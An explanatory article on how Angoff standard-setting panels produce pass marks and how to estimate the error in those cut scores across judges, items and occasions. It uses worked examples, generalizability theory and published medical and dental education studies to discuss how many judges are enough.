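# Reliability of Angoff Cut Scores Across Judges, Items and Occasions

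## How an Angoff cut score is made and why it can change

The Angoff method sets the pass mark of a test. Experts estimate how a barely adequate test taker would do on each item, and the estimates add up to the mark. William Angoff, a researcher at the US Educational Testing Service, outlined the idea in a 1971 handbook chapter, and licensing boards and medical schools have used it heavily since. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of British medical schools in which it was the most common method for both multiple-choice and short-answer papers in final examinations.

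The result is a cut score, the test score that separates two categories such as pass and fail. Because it comes from people's judgement, it might have been different if other experts had set it, or if the same experts had judged other items or done the work in another month. A shift of a few points makes little difference to people who score far above or below the cut, but it can decide whether those close to it get a licence or a degree.

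### The procedure

Chapman (2014), in *Angovian Methods for Standard Setting in Medical Education*, counts only nine sentences on the method in Angoff's 93-page chapter. In the main text, Angoff suggested going through the test and deciding, yes or no, whether a "minimally acceptable person" could answer each item. Nearly everyone now uses "the Angoff method" to mean what he called a slight variation, described in a footnote, in which each judge states the probability that such a person would answer the item correctly.

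To set an Angoff cut score, an organiser brings together a panel of judges who know the subject and the kind of person who takes the test. The panel agrees on a description of the borderline examinee, an imagined test taker who only just belongs in the higher category. Working alone, each judge then gives every item an Angoff rating, the probability that the borderline examinee answers it correctly. Judges usually picture 100 borderline examinees and estimate how many would get the item right, as Ricker (2006) explains in *Setting Cut-Scores*. The sum of a judge's ratings is the number of items that judge expects the borderline examinee to get right, and this is the judge's cut. The panel's cut is the average of the judges' cuts.

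Many panels add a second or third round, in which judges see each other's ratings, discuss them or look at real examinees' results before rating again. These versions are called "modified Angoff".

The cut score depends heavily on the examinee the judges imagine, and panels have described this person in quite different ways. George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, defined the borderline examinee as having exactly a 50:50 chance of passing. This is a little circular, since the judges are there to set the pass mark. The dental lecturers in the study by Ho and colleagues chose someone whose ability was "just sufficient for safe practice" and for the aims of the course, which at least refers to something outside the test. Chapman dislikes the word "borderline". He thinks it leads judges to guess how a shaky student will perform, while "minimally acceptable" directs them to what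 a person must know. He also retells a story in which a colleague asked Angoff whether judges should consider what the person "could" answer or "would" answer, and Angoff replied that he did not think it mattered very much.

Some critics doubt that judges can do the task. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education, which Cizek discusses in *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), suggested that people may be unable to hold such an abstraction in mind, and called the procedure "fundamentally flawed". The evidence Ricker reviews is mixed. Judges did poorly in some studies. In another, their estimates differed from borderline examinees' real success rates by only 0.03 on average, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in such an average.

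### A worked example

Here are made-up ratings from three judges on a test of four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Judge's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| Judge B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 3.00 |
| Judge C | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 2.40 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.60 |

Judge A expects the borderline examinee to get 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 2.40 items right. Judge B expects 3.00 and Judge C 2.40. The panel's cut score is the average, (2.40 + 3.00 + 2.40) / 3 = 2.60 items out of four, or 65%. Adding up the item means in the bottom row gives the same number. Scores on this test are whole numbers, so an examinee must get three items right to pass, but percentages make changes in the cut score easier to see.

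The same arithmetic can be used when the examinee is an AI model. The items are then evaluation tasks, and the cut score is a capability threshold, which *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, includes an invented example in which eight biosecurity experts do a job similar to that of Angoff judges, agreeing over three rounds that a score above 65% would be highly concerning.

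### What can move the cut

Judge B rates every item 0.15 higher than Judge A does. This is stringency, a tendency to give higher ratings than other judges, which raises the cut. Replacing Judge B with a second judge who rates like Judge A would lower the cut from 65% to 60%, with no change in the test or the examinees.

A single strict judge affects the cut score less in a larger panel, but judges can differ widely. Cizek reprints ratings by 13 judges on ten items, collected in two rounds. In the second round, the panel's cut was 73.8%, and individual judges' cuts ranged from 63% to 79%. A panel of only the three most lenient judges would have set the cut at about 67%, compared with about 78% for the three strictest.

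The cut score also depends on which items are on the test. In the worked example, a test made only of items 1 and 2 would have a cut of 75%, and one made only of items 3 and 4 a cut of 55%. Much of that gap is appropriate, because examinees score higher on easier items and the cut should be higher to match. But some of a gap like this can come from judges being wrong about how hard an item is. Suppose borderline examinees really get item 4 right 40% of the time, as Judge A believes. The panel's average for that item is 0.60, so the panel's error adds 0.20 to the cut, and a version of the test without item 4 would not have that excess.

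Judge C accounts for most of it. The last column shows the same cut, 2.40, for Judges A and C, but Judge C is more lenient than Judge A on three items and far more severe on the fourth. Without item 4, Judge C would be the most lenient member of the panel, with a cut of 52% against Judge A's 67%. With a second item like item 4, Judge C would be stricter than Judge A, at 65% to 56%. Because Judge C's stringency depends on the items, subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it.

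Real judges can have the same average rating but rate individual items differently. In the second round of Cizek's table, Judge 6 and Judge 12 both averaged exactly 77%. On item 3, Judge 6 gave 60% and Judge 12 gave 90%, while on item 10, Judge 6 gave 90% and Judge 12 gave 60%. Familiarity may be part of the explanation, since earlier research described by Ho and colleagues found that judges expect less of examinees on items the judges do not know well. Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023) studied the separate topic of whether one judge's ratings fit together (intrajudge consistency) in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*.

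Judges on the same panel share a trainer, a description of the borderline examinee and, in most versions of the method, a discussion. Anything they share can push all of their ratings in the same direction. Suppose the three judges had agreed on a slightly weaker borderline examinee and each had rated every item 0.10 lower. The cut score would drop to 55%, but the gaps between the judges would stay the same, so nobody could detect the shift from this panel's ratings alone. In *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) looked for this effect in six standard-setting exercises, each with three panels. It was less of a concern in two of the exercises, but in the other four the panel accounted for a large part of the total error. They concluded that the variation within one panel is best treated as a lower bound on the variation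 to expect if the exercise were repeated with a new panel.

The difference between two panels' cut scores can depend on the test. In *Standard setting anchor statements*, a group of seven judges and a group of eight rated the same two tests. Their first-round Angoff cuts were 44.6% and 38.4% on one test, about six points apart, and 40.2% and 39.2% on the other. Comparing the groups on the second test alone would have made them look practically equivalent.

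Finally, the same judges may rate the same items differently on another occasion. George and colleagues had a panel rate a 50-item psychiatry paper and repeated the exercise six months later. Only three judges took part both times, and the correlations between their earlier and later ratings were moderate, ranging from 0.59 to 0.74. Correlation does not detect uniform shifts, so a judge who rated every item 0.10 higher the second time would have a perfect correlation but a higher cut score. Ricker suggests that a judge's idea of minimal competence may also drift during a single session, through tiredness, discussion or seeing more of the items.

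These influences all act on the cut at once, so researchers separate them using generalizability theory, a statistical method that splits the variation in ratings into parts due to judges, items, occasions and their combinations. Brennan and Lockwood applied it to Angoff cuts as early as 1980, in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*.

### Agreement, reproducibility and correctness

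Agreement, reproducibility and correctness are different things, though they are easily confused. Agreement is how close the ratings of the judges on one panel are to each other. Reproducibility is whether repeating the exercise with other judges or items, or on another date, would give about the same cut score. Correctness is whether the cut score is in the right place for its purpose.

The dental study is the clearest real case of judges agreeing within panels while the cut score differed between panels. Ho and colleagues divided 12 lecturers at a Malaysian university into two panels of six, matched for experience, gender, ethnicity and rank, and nearly matched for specialism. Both panels had the same training and rated the same 20 multiple-choice and 10 short-answer items over three rounds, with a discussion before the last. On the multiple-choice items, agreement within each panel was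 good. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.87 in one panel and 0.80 in the other, and the standard deviation of individual judges' cuts was under three percentage points in each. Yet one panel's cut was 49.3% and the other's was 65.8%.

The two panels' cut scores were much closer to each other on the short-answer items, even though the judges in one panel were more divided on those items, with a poor intraclass correlation of 0.47. The cuts were 52.0% and 56.7%. The 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but it is not negligible, and a test with six judges per panel could easily miss a real difference.

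It is hard to say why the multiple-choice cuts ended up so far apart. All the judges were new to the method. One panel had a median of 14 years' teaching experience and the other 21.5, and each had a different moderator. Any of these factors could have shifted a whole panel's ratings in the same direction. However, Ho and colleagues list several earlier studies in which independent panels arrived at very similar cuts.

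Discussion makes agreement among judges especially hard to interpret. In Cizek's example, the standard deviation of the judges' cut scores fell from 6.9 points to 4.65 between the two rounds. He warns that one dominant participant could produce the same drop by swaying the others. There would then be no reason to expect a second panel without that person to set the same cut score.

Correctness is even harder to establish, because outside a simulation there is no true cut to compare with. In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) set a true cut and simulated 4,900 panels whose judges varied at random in stringency and accuracy. They then measured how far each panel's cut fell from the true one. Agreement among the judges explained only 5.1% of the variation in that distance. The exact figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, but judges who are all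 too strict by the same amount will always agree perfectly and set the cut too high. The simulated judges also had independent leanings, whereas real judges influence each other, so agreement in a real panel may be an even poorer guide to correctness.

Many specialists would go further and deny that a true cut score exists. Richard Jaeger, whom Cizek quotes, thought there was no right answer "except, perhaps, in the minds of those providing judgment". Kane and Kane (2018), in *Standard Setting 101*, an article for the people who run American bar examinations, argue that people set standards rather than discover them. They would judge a pass mark by whether it achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks. A pass mark that is too low exposes the public to incompetent lawyers, while one that is too high keeps competent lawyers out of the profession.

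Reproducibility matters even if there is no right cut score, because a cut still has error in the sense of its likely distance from the average of all the cuts that similar panels would have set. The professional standards for educational testing published in 1999, which Ricker quotes, call for this kind of estimate of how much the cut might vary if the procedure were repeated.

Differences between panels also raise a question of fairness. A student who scored 58% on the dental school's multiple-choice paper would have passed under one panel's cut score and failed under the other's. Even someone who thinks competence has no natural boundary should find it hard to justify that to the student. Kane and Kane accept that every standard involves judgement, but they want it to be justified and not capricious, and they include consistency across panels among the things to check.

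## Calculating the error in a cut score from one panel's ratings

To calculate the error in a cut score, an investigator first has to decide which conditions, such as the judges, the items or the date, could change if the exercise were repeated. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, point out that no choice is correct for every purpose. The investigator then needs a statistic in which those same conditions vary.

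The simplest way to define the error in an Angoff cut score is to keep the test fixed and vary the judges. The standard error is then the typical distance between one panel's cut score and the average across all the panels that could be drawn from the same pool of experts. One panel is enough to estimate it, because the panel is a sample from the pool and the differences among its members' ratings can be used to estimate how much the pool varies.

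### Splitting each rating into parts

The calculation is easiest when every judge rates every item, which statisticians call a crossed design. Each rating then has four parts:

rating = grand mean + item effect + judge effect + remainder

The grand mean is the average of all the ratings, which is also the panel's cut as a percentage. An item effect is the item's average rating minus the grand mean. A judge effect is the judge's average rating minus the grand mean, so it measures stringency. The remainder is the part of a rating that the grand mean, item effect and judge effect do not account for.

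In the made-up example with three judges and four items, the grand mean is 65%. Item 4 and Judge C each averaged 60%, so each has an effect of −5 points. Adding both effects to the grand mean gives a predicted rating of 55%. Judge C rated item 4 at 85%, so the remainder is +30 points.

A remainder like this could come from Judge C's settled opinion of item 4 or from a slip the judge would not make again. *Generalizability Theory* (Verhelst, 2004) explains that researchers cannot separate the two when each judge rates each item only once. They therefore estimate the sum of the two and usually call it the judge-by-item component.

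Analysis of variance turns these effects into variance components. For each source, it squares the effects, adds them up over all the ratings and divides by the degrees of freedom (the number of effects that are free to vary) to get a mean square. Here is the calculation for the made-up ratings, in squared percentage points.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
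|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,500 | 3 | 500 | (500 − 300) / 3 = 66.7 |
| Judges | 600 | 2 | 300 | (300 − 300) / 4 = 0 |
| Judge by item | 1,800 | 6 | 300 | 300 |

The last column subtracts the judge-by-item mean square because judges' averages would differ a little even if all judges were equally strict overall. Each average includes that judge's remainders, which do not cancel out over a handful of items. The expected mean square for judges is therefore the judge-by-item variance plus the judge variance multiplied by the number of items. Subtracting the judge-by-item mean square and dividing by the number of items leaves the judge variance. The item variance is calculated the same way, but dividing by the number of judges. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) gives the same equations for people taking several forms of a test.

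The estimated judge component in the example is zero, even though Judge B's cut is 15 points above the other two, because remainders as large as 30 points could easily produce a gap of that size in averages of only four items. If Judge B had been slightly more lenient, the estimate would have been negative. A real variance cannot be negative, so analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero.

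Brennan and Lockwood used this approach in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures* to compare the Angoff method with an older one by Leo Nedelsky. *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998) reports that their five judges applied both methods to a 126-item test in a health-related subject. In Nedelsky's method, summarised in *A Study of the Reliability of Nedelsky's Method* (Kastrinos and Livingston, 1982), judges cross out the wrong answers that a student on the edge of failing should be able to reject. The rating is the chance of guessing correctly among the remaining answers. On a question with four options, that chance can only be 25%, 33%, 50% or 100%, so a judge who believes the right figure is 75% cannot record it.

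Brennan and Lockwood estimated how much each method's cut score would vary. They concluded that the methods' differences may matter more than their apparent similarities, and that the restricted scale of Nedelsky's method could be a serious reason to doubt it in some settings.

Later evidence on the choice of method is less clear. Bontempo and his co-authors pooled more than ninety comparisons from ten articles. Nedelsky cuts were significantly lower than Angoff cuts in one analysis, but not in another that allowed for real variation between studies. Cuts also varied at least as much within a method as between methods. Choosing the Angoff method therefore does little to determine where the cut will fall.

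### The standard error of the cut score

If every panel rates the same test, the item effects are the same for all of them and add nothing to the differences between their cuts. (Whether item differences count as error when the items may change is a harder question, which Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, take up.) A new panel does bring new judge effects and new remainders. The judge effects average out over the number of judges, while the remainders average out over every rating in the table. This gives the error variance of the cut:

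error variance = judge variance / number of judges + judge-by-item variance / (number of judges × number of items)

The standard error is its square root.

*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) contains the numbers needed to try this on real ratings. Ten faculty judges rated a 120-item examination in basic medical sciences at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. Five language models also rated the items. The faculty judges had two hours of training, practised on five other questions and saw the students' previous grades. They then worked alone, without discussing the items. Their cut score was 69.13%.

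| Source | Variance component | Share of rating variance | Part of the cut's error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 58.94 | 18.4% | 0 |
| Judges | 52.64 | 16.4% | 52.64 / 10 = 5.26 |
| Judge by item | 209.50 | 65.2% | 209.50 / 1,200 = 0.17 |

The error variance is 5.26 + 0.17, or about 5.44. Its square root is 2.33 percentage points, or nearly three questions on this test. Kassab and colleagues report the same figure under the name "root mean squared error".

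The judge-by-item component is by far the largest in the table, but it makes up only 3% of the cut's error variance because judges' disagreements about particular items mostly cancel out over the panel's 1,200 ratings. The other 97% comes from differences in the judges' overall stringency. A strict judge is strict on all 120 items, so these differences are averaged over only ten judges. Someone who looked only at the shares of rating variance might spend a long time working out why judges disagree about individual items, which would hardly make the cut more stable.

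Some of that disagreement comes from how much of the scale each judge used, not from their views of individual questions. Judge 4's ratings had a standard deviation of 27 points across the questions, while Judge 9 rated nearly every question high and had a standard deviation of 8. A difference like this goes into the judge-by-item component even if both judges would rank the questions in the same order of difficulty.

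When all the judges have rated all the items, dividing the standard deviation of the judges' own cuts by the square root of the number of judges gives the same error as the formula and doesn't require variance components. The ten faculty cuts ran from 59.23% to 81.21%, with a standard deviation of 7.38 points, so the error is 7.38 / √10 = 2.33 points. The two methods agree because each judge's cut already includes that judge's stringency and the average of that judge's remainders. Predicting the error of an untried design, such as a larger panel, still requires the separate components.

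Ricker omits the division and equates the standard error of the final cut with the standard deviation of the judges' cuts. Here that would give an error of 7.38 points, which is more than three times too large. The standard deviation describes how far one judge's cut typically falls from the average, so it would be the right error for a panel of one.

The standard error of the cut is also different from the standard error of measurement, which is the typical error in one examinee's test score. It was about 4.5 points in this study. Kassab and colleagues subtracted the standard error of measurement from the cut, which lowered the pass mark to 64.67%, so that fewer competent students would fail by chance. This doesn't reduce the error in the cut itself. If another panel had set a cut three points higher, the lowered pass mark would also have been three points higher.

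In the same study, 52 of the 73 students passed at the pass mark of 64.67%, and 47 passed at 68.20%, a pass mark that came from a different method. Raising the pass mark by 3.5 points, about one and a half standard errors, therefore changed the result for five students.

### Why the G coefficient does not measure the stability of the cut

Studies of Angoff panels often report a generalizability coefficient, G, which runs from 0 to 1. For the ten faculty judges, Kassab and colleagues report a G of 0.738 and a related coefficient, Φ (phi), of 0.692. Both values are correct, but neither coefficient measures how dependable pass and fail decisions are, although Kassab and colleagues take the values to show "acceptable dependability" for those decisions.

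The mistake is understandable because in most uses of generalizability theory, researchers are measuring people, and G shows how well a test separates strong examinees from weak ones. A table of Angoff ratings has only judges and items, and in this analysis the items take the place of the people. Shavelson and Webb describe a principle of symmetry, developed by Jean Cardinet and others, that lets a researcher choose any side of the table as the thing to measure, but the choice changes what the coefficient means.

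With items as the thing measured, the calculation is:

G = item variance / (item variance + judge-by-item variance / number of judges)

For the faculty panel, G is 58.94 / (58.94 + 209.50 / 10) = 0.738. G therefore measures how well the panel's average ratings separate hard items from easy ones. If a second panel of ten from the same pool rated the test, the two panels' item averages should correlate at about 0.74.

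This formula omits the judge variance. A judge who adds 20 points to every rating raises a ten-member panel's cut by two points but has no effect on G, because the order of the items stays the same. In the faculty data, judge variance accounts for 97% of the cut's error variance.

Φ does include stringency. It measures how well the panel fixes each item's rating as an absolute percentage, where G is concerned only with how items compare, so the judge variance joins the other error in the denominator:

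Φ = item variance / (item variance + judge variance / number of judges + judge-by-item variance / number of judges)

This gives 58.94 / (58.94 + 5.26 + 20.95) = 0.692. Φ falls if judges differ more in stringency, so it is the better of the two coefficients for this purpose. But the error in its denominator is the error in the panel's average rating of a single item, whereas a cut score averages 120 items. The single-item error is about 5.1 points here, and 80% of its variance comes from judge-by-item disagreement. Φ also depends heavily on how varied the items are, because item variance is its numerator, and that variety has no bearing on whether another panel would set the same cut score for this test.

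Changing one component at a time in the faculty data makes this easier to see. Only the first row below is real.

| Faculty data | G | Φ | Standard error of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.738 | 0.692 | 2.33 |
| Item variance of 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Item variance of 500 | 0.960 | 0.950 | 2.33 |
| Judge variance of 0 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.42 |
| Judge variance four times as large | 0.738 | 0.584 | 4.61 |

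A school could reasonably write a test on which every question is about equally hard for borderline examinees. Both coefficients would then be close to zero, but the cut score would be just as stable as before. On a test that mixed trivial questions with nearly impossible ones, both could be above 0.9 without the cut score being any more stable. If all the judges became equally strict, the standard error would fall by more than four fifths, but G would not change.

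The published results contain an inconsistency that affects G but not the standard error. The study gives the standard deviation of the faculty's 120 item averages as 10.92 points, but the variance components imply 8.94. If 10.92 is right, items account for more of the variation, and G should be about 0.86 instead of 0.738. The standard error is 2.33 in either case, because it depends only on the ten judges' cuts.

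G is still useful for checking the panel, because judges who cannot agree on which questions are hard may not understand the questions or may be picturing different examinees. But G measures whether judges agree about difficulty, not whether they are accurate. The faculty's average ratings for each item had a correlation of only 0.437 with the percentage of students who answered it correctly, although those percentages cover the whole class, not just borderline students.

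Brennan (2003) warns in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory* that coefficients almost always need support from other information, especially error variances. The standard error of a pass mark is also in the same units as the scores, so an exam board can count the students who scored within 2.33 points of the cut, which it can't do with a coefficient of 0.738.

### Software and the limits of one panel's data

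A spreadsheet is enough to calculate the standard error when no ratings are missing. The standard error is the standard deviation of the judges' average ratings divided by the square root of the number of judges.

Estimating the variance components requires a two-way analysis of variance, which can be run in general statistics packages or specialised programs such as GENOVA. *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020) lists GENOVA's 1983 manual. *Rapid reliability assessment of Angoff standard setting* (Tavakol, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) introduced an online calculator for Angoff ratings, developed at the University of Nottingham. Kassab and colleagues used a public web application called the Reliability Angoff Calculator. If ratings are missing from the table, the simple equations for the components no longer hold. Shavelson and Webb recommend other estimation methods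 for such data and mention the VARCOMP procedure in SAS.

The formula assumes that the judges worked independently, which software cannot check. Verhelst warns that joint decisions by raters make this kind of analysis "misleading and useless". In Cizek's example, where the 13 judges' cuts moved closer together between rounds, the shortcut gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the first round and 1.3 for the second. If the judges had influenced each other, their second-round ratings were not 13 independent pieces of evidence, and 1.3 is too small. Using the first-round ratings avoids the problem, but it gives the error of a cut that the panel went on to revise.

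The faculty judges in the Emirates rated independently, but they had all learned the method from the same trainer and looked at the same sheet of student grades. The 2.33 points do not include any errors they might share as a result.

The formula also assumes that the judges are a random sample, which they almost never are. The school chose its ten judges from basic science teachers who knew the curriculum and had taught it for at least two years. Shavelson and Webb discuss a looser condition, exchangeability, which here would mean that the teachers who were left out could have swapped places with those who took part. That seems plausible for other teachers at the same school but much less so for practising doctors or staff at another university, so the 2.33 points should not be applied to panels of those people.

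Even for the right pool, an estimate from a few judges is rough. Shavelson and Webb call estimating variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. In simulations they describe, stable estimates needed at least eight levels of each source of variation, though those designs had one more source than this one. Most tests have far more than eight items, but many panels have fewer than eight judges.

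The standard errors of the variance components can be calculated from the sampling variance of a mean square, which is about twice its square divided by its degrees of freedom. Ten faculty judges give only nine degrees of freedom, so the judge component of 52.64 has a standard error of about 26, half its size. The judge-by-item component of 209.50 has 1,071 degrees of freedom and a standard error of only 9. The judge component matters most to the cut score but is estimated much less precisely than the judge-by-item component, which barely affects it. Adding items to the test would not make the estimate of the judge component much more precise, since there would still be only ten judges.

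If judges' cuts follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard error itself runs from about 1.6 to 4.3 points. With only five judges, as in Brennan and Lockwood's study, it would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A normal distribution is doubtful here, because three of the faculty judges set cuts between 77% and 81% and the other seven set cuts between 59% and 69%. This gap could be chance, or the pool could contain two groups with different ideas of a borderline student. If there are two groups, the cut score would depend heavily on how many judges from each were on the panel. Kassab and colleagues suggest that differences in the judges' subject expertise may have contributed to the variation, but they do not report which judge taught which subject.

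An interval around the cut should also allow for this uncertainty. The usual rule of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors assumes that the standard error is known. With ten judges there are nine degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.26, which gives a 95% interval of about 63.9% to 74.4% for the average cut that panels from this pool would set. The interval is more than ten points wide even though the judges were trained and each rated 120 items.

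## Deciding how many judges are enough

More judges would narrow the ten-point interval around the faculty's cut score, but how many are enough depends on the tolerance the organiser chooses, which is the largest error in the cut score that the people relying on the test can accept. The organiser can state it as a number of items or percentage points, a fraction of the standard error of measurement, or a number of examinees whose results may change. With judges like the ten in the Emirates, a panel of 11 would meet one published tolerance, but another would require more than 300 judges.

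### Choosing a tolerance

Jaeger and Keller-McNulty (1991), in *Procedures for Eliciting and Using Judgments of the Value of Observed Behaviors*, advised the US military on minimum standards for tests of practical job skills. They thought the standard error of the cut score should ideally be less than half a raw-score point. About 95% of panels would then set a cut score within one point of the average for all such panels.

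A half-point tolerance is very demanding on a long test. On the faculty's 120-item exam, half a point is 0.42 of a percentage point, and the school would need 314 judges to reach it. On a ten-item test, half a point is five percentage points, and three similar judges would be enough. A tolerance in percentage points doesn't tighten as the test gets longer, but someone still has to justify accepting an error of two percentage points and not three.

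Jaeger and Keller-McNulty accepted that their ideal might cost too much. As an alternative, they suggested comparing the error in the cut with the standard error of measurement. An examinee near the cut can get the wrong result because the panel set an unusual cut or because the test score was a little off. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up:

total error = √(standard error of measurement² + standard error of the cut²)

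The standard error of measurement on the faculty's exam was about 4.5 points. If the error in the cut were half of that, the combined error would be √(4.5² + 2.25²) = 5.03 points, 12% more than with a cut that had no error. The increase is small because an error half as large has a quarter of the variance.

Jaeger and Keller-McNulty calculated the effects of one half and one tenth (which adds 0.5%) as illustrations. Kaftandjieva's *Methods for Setting Cut Scores in Criterion-referenced Achievement Tests* (2010) traces the fractions that became rules. In another 1991 article, Jaeger recommended a maximum of one quarter to keep the cut score's contribution to the total error very small. Kaftandjieva considers this extremely strict and very hard to meet with fewer than 20 judges. Cohen, Kane and Crooks proposed a more liberal maximum of one half in 1999, and Kaftandjieva describes one third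 as a compromise.

| Largest allowed error in the cut | Source | Increase in total error | Judges needed for the faculty's exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of measurement error | Cohen, Kane and Crooks | 12% | 11 |
| 1/3 of measurement error | Compromise in Kaftandjieva | 5% | 25 |
| 1/4 of measurement error | Jaeger | 3% | 43 |

Going from 11 judges to 43 would lower the total error from 5.0 to 4.6 points, so a medical school would have little reason to recruit the 32 extra teachers.

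But the total error describes one examinee at a time. Measurement errors help some examinees and hurt others, so they partly cancel out in the pass rate, while an error in the cut moves the pass mark in the same direction for everybody. An exam board that cares about the pass rate should therefore not find the 12% very reassuring.

These fractions also allow more error in the cut score when the test is less reliable, although low reliability is a poor reason to set the cut less carefully. The faculty's exam had a reliability of 0.91. If its reliability had been 0.75 with the same spread of scores, its standard error of measurement would have been 7.5 points, and four judges would have satisfied the one-half rule.

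Examinees would probably care most about how many results a different panel would change. In the Emirates, raising the pass mark by 3.5 points changed five results, or about 1.4 students per percentage point. At that rough rate, the school would need 13 judges for a shift of one standard error to change no more than three results, and 28 judges for it to change no more than two.

The number of judges needed depends on how many examinees score close to the cut. All 78 students passed the psychiatry paper that George and colleagues studied, at a pass mark of 58%, so a more lenient panel would not have changed any results. *Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging* (MacCann and Stanley, 2004) examined the New South Wales School Certificate, which about 80,000 students took each year. The mathematics scores had a standard deviation of about 22 marks out of 100. If they were roughly normally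 distributed, moving a cut near the middle of the range by one mark would change the results of about 1,450 students. A limit on the number of changed results would be far harder to meet there than in a class of 73, so a large exam may need a limit on the percentage instead.

### Projecting the error to other panel sizes

For one judge rating 120 items, the faculty's variance components give a cut score variance of 52.64 + 209.50 / 120 = 54.39, or a standard deviation of 7.37 points. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of the number of judges gives the errors in the table. The last column uses the rate of 1.4 students per point.

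| Judges | Standard error (points) | Standard error (items) | Fraction of measurement error | Increase in total error | Results changed by a shift of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.26 | 5.1 | 0.95 | 38% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 4.0 | 0.73 | 24% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 2.8 | 0.52 | 13% | 3.3 |
| 15 | 1.90 | 2.3 | 0.42 | 9% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 0.37 | 7% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1.35 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 4% | 1.9 |

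The real panel of ten narrowly missed the one-half rule. Adding five judges would reduce the error from 3.30 to 2.33 points for a panel of five, but only from 1.90 to 1.65 for a panel of 15. Each added judge reduces the error by less than the one before, and the curve has no sharp bend to mark a stopping point. Halving the error takes four times as many judges at any panel size.

Small panels also give a poor estimate of their own error, so their 95% intervals need a larger multiplier. The multiplier is 4.30 for three judges, 2.78 for five and 2.05 for thirty, compared with 2.26 for the ten faculty judges. If the judges' cuts varied as much as in the Emirates, the margin around the cut score would be plus or minus 18 points for a panel of three, about 9 for a panel of five and under 3 for a panel of thirty.

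The projections are uncertain because they all depend on the spread of ten judges' cut scores. The estimate that the one-half rule requires 11 judges has a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 36.

An organiser can deal with this by treating the planned number of judges as provisional. If the first ratings give a standard error above the tolerance, the organiser can train more judges and add their ratings. The decision to recruit should depend only on the standard error, because an organiser who also looked at the cut score could keep adding judges until it reached a convenient value.

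The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of judges, which is unrealistic in a small field. Suppose only 20 people were qualified to judge the faculty's exam, and the school wanted to know how close a panel would come to the average cut of those 20. Seven judges would satisfy the one-half rule, because they make up over a third of the qualified judges. The school would still need 11 judges if it wanted a cut that also held for teachers elsewhere, because the smaller error applies only to those 20 people.

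All these numbers assume that the cut score is the mean of the judges' cuts. Some exam boards use the median instead, which has a standard error about 25% larger when the judges' cuts are normally distributed. The school would then need 17 judges instead of 11.

### What studies of real panels recommend

In *How many raters should be used for establishing cutoff scores with the Angoff method?*, Hurtz and Hertz (1999) applied generalizability theory to ratings from eight licensing exams. George and colleagues cite their recommendation of 10 to 15 judges. In the Emirates, panels of that size would have standard errors of 2.3 to 1.9 points, close to half the measurement error. The recommendation is sensible for an exam board that accepts an error of that size but much too low for one that wants Jaeger's one quarter.

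Verhoeven, van der Steeg and colleagues (1999), in *Reliability and credibility of an angoff standard setting procedure in progress testing*, were more optimistic. They studied a progress test, which samples everything a medical student should know by the end of the degree. Eight recent graduates rated 146 items, and the researchers projected the results to the full 250-item test. They concluded that ten judges would be enough for precision within one percentage point.

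The graduates' cuts had a standard deviation of about 3.2 points if that one point is a standard error, and less if it is a wider margin. The Emirates faculty's cuts had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so it would take 54 such judges to reach a standard error of one point on a 250-item test. Kassab and colleagues think the low variation in progress-test studies probably reflects the setting, the type of exam and the judges rather than the standard-setting method.

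The choice of recent graduates may well matter. George and colleagues describe a later study by Verhoeven's group in which recent graduates agreed with each other more than the item writers did. An organiser can therefore reduce the standard error by recruiting similar judges, but the cut score is then only known to be stable for that kind of judge. Ten recent graduates could produce a precise cut score that still differs from the one their teachers would choose.

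Fowell, Fewtrell and McLaughlin (2008), in *Estimating the Minimum Number of Judges Required for Test-centred Standard Setting*, analysed written papers at Liverpool's medical school. Judges used a modified Angoff method for short-answer papers and the Ebel method for extended-matching papers, in which students choose from a long list of options. The standard errors ranged from 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. To keep the standard error below two points, the school needed at least ten judges using ratings made before discussion, or at least six using ratings made afterwards.

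The lower number depends on ratings that were no longer independent. In the New South Wales Higher School Certificate, MacCann and Stanley saw the judges in some courses all agree on the same cut by the last round. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, which implies that a single judge would have been enough. Discussion may have improved the Liverpool cuts, but a smaller spread afterwards cannot show that it did, so ten is the safer number.

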